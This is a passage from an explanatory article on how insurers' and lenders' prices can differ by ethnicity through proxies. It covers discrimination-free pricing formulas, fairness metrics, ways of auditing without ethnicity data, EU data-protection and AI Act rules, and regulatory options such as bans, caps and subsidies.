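| €504 | €464 | €560 | €520 | −€13 |

In the last row, minority customers pay less on average even though prices are higher in the neighbourhood with more minority residents. An insurer that never uses ethnicity could produce this result if, for example, minority customers in each area had cheaper cars.

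Smaller areas usually reduce the uncertainty because their residents are more alike. Even so, Barakov and colleagues report that nine in ten of the FCA's neighbourhoods have a minority share below 48.5%. Their comparison of an entirely minority neighbourhood with an entirely white one is therefore largely extrapolation.

The researchers also had to combine Asian, Black, mixed and other residents into one group because the numbers in many neighbourhoods were too small to separate them reliably. If one of these groups paid more and another less, the combined figure could hide both differences.

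### What a matched quote can and cannot isolate

A tester can request two insurance quotes using details that are identical except for birthplace, without knowing any customer's ethnicity. If the prices differ by more than they do between identical requests, the insurer must be using birthplace or something derived from it. BBC Verify tested addresses the same way, according to Motor Finance Online. Matched quotes can provide strong evidence that a seller uses a particular variable, even if the seller keeps its algorithm secret.

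Tests that change one detail at a time are weaker evidence of how much more a group pays, because real people differ in many ways at once. Someone who moves from South to North in a test keeps the same job, car and savings, but the people who actually live in North may have different ones. Minority customers may be more likely to rent, pay monthly and have held a licence for only a short time, and an insurer may charge extra for each of these or for the combination.

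In the worked example, the insurer that also based its prices on use of the messaging app charged low-income customers €42 more if they had it and high-income customers about €30 more. A tester who changed only the invented customer's income would find a difference of €104 or €116, depending on whether that customer used the app. Minority customers paid €57.70 more on average than majority customers, but the tester could not calculate that gap from these differences without knowing how many customers in each ethnic group had each combination of income and app use.

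A tester could instead take complete profiles from a survey that records ethnicity and request a quote for each person. The average price difference between ethnic groups would reflect how traits cluster in real people, but it would no longer show which trait caused it. A thorough test would use both kinds of quotes.

### Collecting ethnicity without showing it to the seller

An auditor can estimate the average price gap by finding out the ethnicity of only a random sample of customers. In the original worked example, a sample of about 2,000 would usually give the gap to within €5. Real tariffs vary much more, so a real audit would need a larger sample, especially to compare several ethnic groups.

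The FCA could draw on its Financial Lives survey, which supplied the ethnicity data for its mortgage study. Barakov and colleagues matched the survey to the motor policies too, but only to check how well the policies represented each ethnic group. Adults from minority groups respond less often. Weighting can correct for low response, but not for differences in price between people who answer and similar people who don't.

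A trusted third party, rather than the seller, could hold customers' answers about their ethnicity. The seller would send its prices and rating variables to the third party, which would combine them with the ethnicity data and return only the test results. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, recommended exploring such intermediaries. Customers might be more willing to state their ethnicity if the company setting their price never learned it, though they would have to trust another organisation with it.

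Even the third party need not know anyone's true ethnicity. In randomised response, a technique from 1965, chance decides whether a person gives a true or a false answer. Suppose each customer in the worked example privately uses a random device that tells 80% of them to state their true group and 20% to state the other one. Nobody can tell whether a particular answer is true. Only half of those who report belonging to the minority really do, and about 6% of those who report belonging to the majority are in fact from the minority. The price gap between the reported groups is therefore

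€33.75 × (0.50 − 0.06) = about €15

The auditor knows how often people give false answers, so they can correct for them and recover the €33.75. This simple correction works because the false answers, unlike BISG's errors, are unrelated to income and address. They do add noise, so the auditor needs roughly four times as many customers for the same precision.

Zhang and colleagues extend this idea from average prices to whole pricing models. The insurer sends the third party its claims data and its rating variables, which it can first transform to conceal details. The third party holds ethnicity data only in deliberately altered form. From both sources, it estimates what customers with the same characteristics would cost in each ethnic group, which an auditor needs to know to calculate a proxy effect. The method also covers cases where the third party does not know how often the answers are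 false. Using BISG estimates instead would be risky, however, because their errors depend on where people live.

### What European data protection law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but the customer must give it freely, and someone who needs insurance may fear that refusing will raise the price. Another exception covers processing that the law permits for reasons of substantial public interest.

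Estimating ethnicity probably does not avoid the prohibition. In a 2022 case about data that could reveal a person's sexual orientation (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held that information can be sensitive even if it reveals a protected trait indirectly. A BISG probability attached to a named customer would very likely count as sensitive.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 is more permissive, allowing organisations to process ethnicity data to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, subject to safeguards. If a British insurer lacks this data, that is therefore largely its own choice.

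The EU's AI Act of 2024 used the public-interest exception to allow ethnicity data for detecting and correcting bias, but only in high-risk AI systems and only by providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system.

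A car insurer that prices with machine learning has therefore been able to rely on Article 4a since 27 July 2026. A tariff that staff write by hand, such as the town's two postcode prices, is probably not an AI system, so the article would not help an insurer test it.

An organisation may process ethnicity data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, control who has access and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so an insurer that wants to repeat the test every year may have to ask its customers again.

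Another condition forbids other parties to access the data, which makes it harder to use the trusted third party that statisticians recommend. An insurer that collected customers' ethnicity might be unable to share it with the third party, unless a contractor working for the insurer does not count as another party. The third party could collect the data directly, but it might need customers' explicit consent, since Article 4a covers only providers and deployers.

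The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity requirement, but its scope is still broad because it covers any AI system whose bias could lead to unlawful discrimination.

### Which pricing systems are high-risk?

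Article 4a permits testing but does not require it. Only providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, and those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Car insurance, home insurance and ordinary retail prices are not on the list.

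The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. A life insurer could therefore introduce a pricing model in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

It is also unsettled which models the Act covers. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines in 2026. According to Hadjistyllis's summary for European actuaries, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), these guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models are included. In credit, a model that scores borrowers is clearly on the list, but a separate model that adds a margin based on what each borrower will accept may not be.

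Where the duties apply, they could help claimants as well as regulators. Equality bodies can request, through the authority that supervises AI systems, the documentation that firms keep under the Act. The firm's records of its own bias tests could supply some of the evidence that individual customers can rarely get.

### Should firms ask?

Supporters of collecting ethnicity data argue that a firm cannot detect a price gap between ethnic groups without it. Citizens Advice fears that other data could act as a proxy for ethnicity, so it has asked the FCA to make insurers audit and account for their pricing decisions, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty*. An insurer that doesn't ask about ethnicity also avoids learning of a gap it would then have to justify or correct.

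Opponents of recording ethnicity point out that the data could leak or that a firm could use them to set prices. Europeans have a particular reason for caution, because the Nazi occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers to find Jews. Many people also don't fit a single category, and those who have experienced discrimination may be the least willing to state their ethnicity, so the data could miss the customers the test is meant to protect.

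These are good objections to a compulsory question on every quote form, where customers would reasonably suspect that the answer affects the price. They are weaker objections to a regulator or statistics office running a voluntary survey of a sample of existing customers. The pricing staff would never see the answers, and the test would not depend on guessing ethnicity from addresses. Someone would still have to pay for the survey, and insurers would have to hand over their models and claims data.

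## Can the effect be removed from a price, and who then pays more?

An insurer can remove the proxy effect from its prices and still charge one ethnic group more on average. It can also close the whole gap, but then customers with low claims pay more. In the worked example, the 1,000 customers' claims total €448,000, and any new tariff has to raise the same amount.

If the insurer stops using income and has nothing else to price by, it must charge everyone €448, which removes the ethnic gap. The 640 high-income customers, including 80 from the minority, each pay €40.50 more than before, and the 360 low-income customers each pay €72 less. Two thirds of the savings go to majority customers, because they make up two thirds of the low-income group.

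A single price lasts only if every insurer has to charge one. If one insurer did so alone, a competitor that still prices by income would win its high-income customers. The remaining customers would cost €520 on average, so the insurer would have to charge them the price they paid before.

### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, proposed a smaller correction that keeps income in the tariff:

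h(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*, *d*) × P\*(*d*)

As before, μ(*x*, *d*) is the expected cost of a customer with characteristics *x* in group *d*. Each group's weight, P\*(*d*), is the same for every *x*, but in the unaware price the weight varies with *x*.

The natural weights are each group's share of all customers, here 80% and 20%. The price is then 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 460 = €412 for high-income customers and 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 560 = €512 for low-income customers. The surcharge on low income falls from €112.50 to €100.

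| Tariff | High income | Low income | Ethnic gap | Typical distance from expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware price | €407.50 | €520 | €33.75 | €23 |
| Discrimination-free price | €412 | €512 | €30 | €24 |
| Single price | €448 | €448 | €0 | €59 |

The last column shows the root mean square difference between what customers pay and the average cost of customers with the same income and ethnicity. Removing the €3.75 proxy effect makes prices only slightly less accurate, but also removing the €30 composition effect makes them much less accurate.

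The correction has a larger effect if the insurer also bases prices on messaging-app use, which had raised the gap to €57.70. App use makes no difference to cost within an ethnic group, so it does not affect the discrimination-free price. Everyone again pays €412 or €512, and the gap falls to €30.

The insurer needs ethnicity data to calculate these prices, because it cannot otherwise know that minority customers cost €60 more at the same income. But it does not need to know the ethnicity of the person asking for a quote. Zhang and colleagues propose that a trusted third party do the calculation and send the insurer the estimated costs for each group along with the finished prices.

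*What is Fair?*, a 2023 follow-up by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, gives a shortcut that avoids modelling each group's costs separately. The insurer fits its ordinary model but weights each past customer by P(*d*) / P(*d* | *x*), the group's overall share divided by its share among similar customers. Each low-income minority customer counts as 0.2 ÷ ⅓ = 0.6 of a customer, and each low-income majority customer as 1.2. The weighted average cost at low income is then exactly €512.

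Neither method works if a category contains only one group. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a "girls' college degree" as a rating factor. No man has one, so the insurer can't estimate what a man with one would cost. It has to drop the factor or assume that the difference between the sexes is the same as in other categories. A tariff that uses detailed birthplaces could have the same problem with ethnicity.

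### When revenue no longer balances

The discrimination-free prices in the table raise exactly the €448,000 needed to cover claims, because minority customers cost €60 more at both income levels. Suppose they instead cost 15% more at each level, which is €60 at high income and €75 at low income. The discrimination-free prices become €412 and €515, and the insurer collects €720 less than it pays out in claims. The shortfall arises because both prices are calculated as if a fifth of customers belonged to the minority, while the actual share is a third among low-income customers, where the extra cost is higher.

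Lindholm and colleagues find a larger shortfall in an invented health insurance portfolio with 112 claims. Women claim more often than men, and most smokers are women. The discrimination-free prices cover only 110.77 claims, about 1% too few. To make up the shortfall, the insurer can add the same amount to every price, raise all prices by the same percentage, or change the weights given to women and men. The last option would raise the weight for women from 44.8% to 48.3%.

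### The correction can hurt the minority

A proxy effect can also favour the minority, and removing it then widens the gap in average prices. In the earlier variant with biased credit scores, minority customers cost €60 less than majority customers with the same score, but more of them had low scores. Moving from unaware to discrimination-free prices lowers the price for high scores from €392.50 to €388 and raises the price for low scores from €480 to €488. Minority customers then pay €30 more than majority customers on average, up from €26.25, although their average cost is lower.

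The formula does not account for which group has been disadvantaged. Lindholm and colleagues point out that if the labels "woman" and "man" are swapped in their example, the same calculation protects men. They do not present the formula as a correction for past or current injustice, and they do not claim that it matches any country's legal definition of discrimination.

### Failing every common fairness test

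Computer scientists usually test a prediction for fairness in one of three ways. Demographic parity requires prices to have the same distribution in each group. Equalised odds requires this only among customers who turn out to have the same claims. Predictive parity requires customers who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims, whatever their group.

The discrimination-free price in the worked example fails all three:

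- **Demographic parity:** minority customers pay €30 more on average.
- **Predictive parity:** among customers who pay €512, those from the minority cost €560 and those from the majority €500.
- **Equalised odds:** most drivers make no claim in a given year, whether rich or poor, so among drivers without a claim the minority is still poorer and still pays more.

The conflict remains even without the €60 cost difference. In a 2022 discussion paper, Lindholm and colleagues tested the price in an example with two permitted variables, where the protected characteristic adds nothing to the expected claim. The price involves no proxying, and they consider it uncontroversial. It still fails demographic parity because the variable that determines it has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic. It also fails predictive parity because the other variable, which the price does not use,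 affects how widely claims vary around their average.

Another objection to demographic parity is that it depends on who an insurer's customers are. An insurer whose customers show the 0.1 correlation could not price by that variable alone, but a competitor whose customers show no correlation could.

A price can also satisfy demographic parity and still contain a proxy effect. The 2023 follow-up constructs a case in which the composition effect and the proxy effect are equal and opposite, so the groups pay the same on average. The price still depends partly on what the permitted variables reveal about the protected characteristic, but an audit that compared only average prices would miss this.

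Some methods achieve demographic parity by adjusting each customer's data or price according to their group. In the worked example, the insurer could add €6 to the discrimination-free price for majority customers and subtract €24 for minority customers. Both groups would then pay €448 on average, but a majority customer would pay €30 more than a minority neighbour with the same income, because of their ethnicity. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the follow-up, calls this a paradox, because the insurer removes proxying by introducing direct discrimination. In Europe, the insurer would need to show that the discount was a lawful measure to compensate for disadvantage.

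Conditional demographic parity is less strict because it allows price differences that come from accepted rating factors. Huang and Xin, in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, present it as a middle ground. If income is an accepted factor, both the discrimination-free price and the unaware price pass this test.

The statistical aim is therefore narrower than the legal one. An insurer that charges discrimination-free prices still has to justify the remaining €30, but its defence is stronger because the €100 surcharge no longer includes anything for ethnicity. Conversely, if a proxy effect puts no protected group at a disadvantage, the insurer may have no legal reason to remove it.

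### Pursuing several aims at once

Since no price can satisfy every definition of fairness, some researchers look for a compromise. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) judged pricing models on accuracy and three kinds of fairness. Group fairness meant that women and men got similar prices on average. Individual fairness meant that customers with almost the same characteristics got almost the same price. Counterfactual fairness meant that a customer's price would not change if their gender did.

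The researchers used an algorithm that imitates evolution. It creates many combinations of two pricing models, keeps those that no other combination beats on every aim, and mixes them to make new ones. The researchers then chose one of the remaining combinations by giving a weight of 30% each to accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness, and 10% to counterfactual fairness.

The table shows the results for 100,000 car insurance policies, using machine learning.

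| Model | Prediction error | Women's average price as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 459.10 | 74% |
| Leaves gender out | 462.37 | 89% |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.30 | 88% |
| Removes each variable's correlation with gender | 465.78 | 95% |
| Combined model | 462.71 | 94% |

The combined model came close to equal average prices, and its error was less than 1% higher than that of the model that uses gender. It also did best on individual fairness, but not on counterfactual fairness. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and an insurer or regulator with other priorities would have picked a different model.

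The small differences in error are hard to interpret because most of the error comes from accidents nobody can predict. Even a poor model therefore looks only slightly worse than a good one. In theory, the model that leaves gender out should predict at least as well as the discrimination-free price, because both use the same variables and the model is fitted only for accuracy. Its slightly larger error is probably due to chance or to the way the models were fitted.

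Boonen and colleagues also examined who paid more under the fairer prices. Compared with prices that used gender, young women paid more than their expected cost and young men paid less. In a second, smaller dataset, younger customers mostly subsidised older ones of the same sex. A rule meant to treat two groups equally can therefore shift costs between age groups, or onto the low-risk members of the group with lower prices.

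*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) reduces the choice to a single number, α, which sets how strictly fairness limits the insurer's prices. A separate condition keeps prices high enough for the insurer to stay solvent. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, these constraints add only a limited amount to the prediction error. An insurer can use this limit to judge how much accuracy it might lose, but it still has to choose α.

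None of this work tests ethnicity in a real tariff. Gender is easier to study because insurers often record it and the two groups are about the same size. If one group were a small minority, the estimated costs would be less reliable, and so would any correction based on them.

### How price optimisation can undo the correction

The premium a customer pays can include a margin on top of the expected claims cost. Suppose the insurer adopts the discrimination-free costs of €412 and €512, then adds a €20 margin for customers who use the messaging app, because they seldom compare offers. Since 80% of minority customers and 10% of majority customers use the app, the margin widens the average gap between the groups by €14, to €44, which is more than before the insurer corrected its cost model.

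In *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026), Huang and Shimao modelled the whole pricing process, from predicted claims to customers' responses and the insurer's choice of price. They used two French car insurance datasets, with gender as the protected characteristic. They simulated the customers' responses from earlier studies of demand, according to Huang's slides for the All Actuaries Summit (2024).

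According to the slides, women paid lower prices than men but higher margins above their expected cost. Fairness rules for the cost model narrowed the price gap but widened the gap in margins. Forcing average prices to be equal made the margins much more unequal, because an insurer earns more from a group that costs less and pays the same.

A regulator therefore has to decide which of the two should be equal. In the worked example, if prices were equal, the insurer would earn €18 on the average majority customer, who costs €430, and lose €72 on the average minority customer, who costs €520.

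Huang and Shimao also found that small losses of accuracy can be expensive. Huang estimates that a drop of less than 1% in accuracy can cut an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*. The differences in error that Boonen and colleagues found may therefore matter more to an insurer than they appear to. Some customers also gain and others lose, even when the average effect on customers is small. Firms that expect a rule requiring equal outcomes may invest less in accurate models, according to research that Huang and Hooker cite.

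One remedy is to ban margins that depend on how customers respond to prices. In the simulations on the slides, such a ban made customers worse off when there was only one insurer, but helped both sexes when insurers competed. A monopolist that cannot give discounts to price-sensitive customers will probably charge them more, and some will stop buying. Because demand was simulated, the results are better evidence that a ban can either help or hurt customers than of how large the effect would be in a real market.

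*Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) instead builds fairness into the estimate of how customers respond to prices. The seller considers only demand models that lead to similar prices, or similar demand, in both groups, and picks the one that best fits its sales data. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, standard methods can reliably find that model.

### Banning credit scores or postcodes

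Regulators more often restrict the use of a variable than prescribe a pricing formula. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar car insurers from using credit records to set prices. California also requires insurers to give a driver's safety record, mileage and experience more weight than factors such as ZIP code.

In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study, using credit scores raised Black customers' average predicted cost by 10%, so removing the scores would lower that cost by about 9%. This gives an idea of what a ban on credit scores might do, but the study compared predicted costs, not the prices insurers charged before and after a ban.

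After the EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex took effect in December 2012, the gap between men's and women's average car premiums in Britain widened. It was £27 before the ban and £101 four years later, according to figures from the comparison website Confused.com that the Guardian reported in 2017. One possible reason is that men drive more powerful cars or have more convictions, since insurers could still price by both. The economist Stephen McDonald also found signs in 2015 that insurers had changed young drivers' prices according to how male-dominated their occupation was, which would make occupation a proxy for sex. A general rise in premiums may also explain part of the wider gap.

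Removing information can also hurt poor people with good records. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, estimated how this changed lenders' predictions. Poorer people who had defaulted looked safer than before, while poorer people with no defaults looked riskier. Borrowing rose 11.8% in the group that looked safer, fell 6.4% in the group that looked riskier, and fell 3.5% overall.

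Banning insurers from using credit scores could lower prices for members of an ethnic minority who have poor scores and raise them for members who have good scores. Whether the group gains on average depends on its mix of scores and on what insurers use instead.

### Larger territories, caps and subsidies

A regulator can leave a variable in the tariff but limit its effect on the price. In the invented town, capping the price difference between postcodes at €100 would lead to prices of €540 in North and €440 in South if the insurer's revenue stayed the same. The gap between the ethnic groups would fall from €50 to €25. Every household in South would pay €40 more, including the 800 minority households there.

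Merging postcodes into larger territories usually works in the same direction, but the result depends on which areas the insurer merges. If it joins a cheap district where many minority households live to an expensive one where few do, the minority pays more.

Lowering premiums for high-risk drivers may also increase claims. *The Effects of Regulated Premium Subsidies on Insurance Costs* (Weiss, Tennyson and Regan, 2010) compares American states over almost two decades. States whose regulation held down some drivers' premiums had more claims and higher costs per insured car, probably partly because cheaper insurance led high-risk drivers to buy cars or drive more. The study covered price regulation in general, so a cap on postcode differences alone might have a much smaller effect.

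Restrictions have had some better results in lending. A 2009 US law limited how far credit card companies could raise a borrower's interest rate in response to new information. According to Scott Nelson's *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (2025), rates became a third less dispersed and fell on average. But for more than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers, rates rose above what they were willing to pay. Pricing borrowers less individually reduced lenders' margins, which helps explain how customers could gain overall.

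A subsidy avoids shifting the cost to other policyholders. If the government gave each low-income customer in the worked example a €50 voucher, the ethnic gap would fall by €15 and the vouchers would cost €18,000. Insurers could keep their prices in line with costs, and nobody would need to record ethnicity. Two thirds of the money would go to the ethnic majority, as with the single price. That is a drawback only if the aim is to help the minority specifically rather than poor drivers in general.

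*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulates a regulator that uses AI to set taxes on insurers and lenders. In markets modelled on US health insurance and consumer credit, the taxes improved the paper's measure of fairness in who buys the product by up to 16% compared with no regulation. Real sellers might avoid such a tax in ways the simulated sellers could not.

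### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Models that predict claims about equally well can produce different gaps between groups. An insurer can fit many such models and choose one with a small gap. New York's guidance and the European test of necessity both encourage this.

In the worked example, removing the messaging app from the model reduces the ethnic gap by about €24. It increases the overall prediction error by less than 0.01%, if a driver's yearly claims typically vary by €1,500 around their expected value. Despite this small loss of accuracy, removing the app changes low-income customers' prices by as much as €28, and a competitor that used it could attract the customers who cost less to insure.

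Firms and auditors can therefore disagree about when two models are equally good. The American lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model for several years. The final report, in 2024, recorded an impasse over how to weigh a loss of accuracy against a smaller gap in loan approvals between Black and white applicants, and neither side could point to a clear legal standard.

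If the composition effect comes from a factor that really predicts costs, no equally accurate model will remove it.

### Should prices match costs?

Insurers defend risk-based pricing on the grounds that lower-risk customers should not subsidise riskier ones. According to *Triple-I Defends Risk-Based Pricing as Key to Affordable Insurance* (2025), the Insurance Information Institute, an American industry body, makes this argument and adds that risk-based pricing keeps insurers solvent. Risk-based prices can also reward people for reducing their risk, for example by driving less.

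Risk-based pricing is defended on grounds of fairness as well as efficiency. The law article *Premium Justice* makes the fairness argument and raises the question of whether insurance should equalise what people pay or what they get for their money. With a single price of €448, low-income minority customers would receive cover worth €560, while high-income majority customers would receive cover worth €400.

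Critics reply that a price can match costs and still repeat an old injustice, as when residents of a once-redlined district pay higher car insurance premiums because of the conditions that redlining left behind. Driving carefully does little to lower these premiums, and because the insurance is compulsory, residents can avoid paying only by giving up their cars.

Actuaries disagree about this. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Unfair by design* (2026), an essay on car insurance, asks whether pricing models should reflect the world as it is or help to make it more equal, and proposes a different way of sharing risk. In *That's Not Fair!*, Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues (2025) trace the tension to the fact that insurance is a form of social protection that companies sell for profit.

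Much of the dispute is about who should pay for redistribution. A defender of risk-based pricing can accept that redlined districts deserve help and still prefer to fund it through taxes rather than higher premiums for other drivers, some of whom are also poor. This argument is good when a government is willing to pay. In Britain, the advisory groups that considered affordability did not take up the proposal for vouchers, so drivers in poor areas still bear the cost.

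The principle of matching prices to costs also does not settle what to do about proxies. Low-income customers in the worked example cost €520 on average, so a strict supporter of the principle would keep the unaware price, including the €12.50 that comes from proxying. But the same principle would justify charging low-income minority customers €560, which European and British law forbid even if the figure is accurate. Anyone who accepts that ban accepts that some accurate prices are unfair, and needs a separate reason to let an insurer recover part of the same difference through income.
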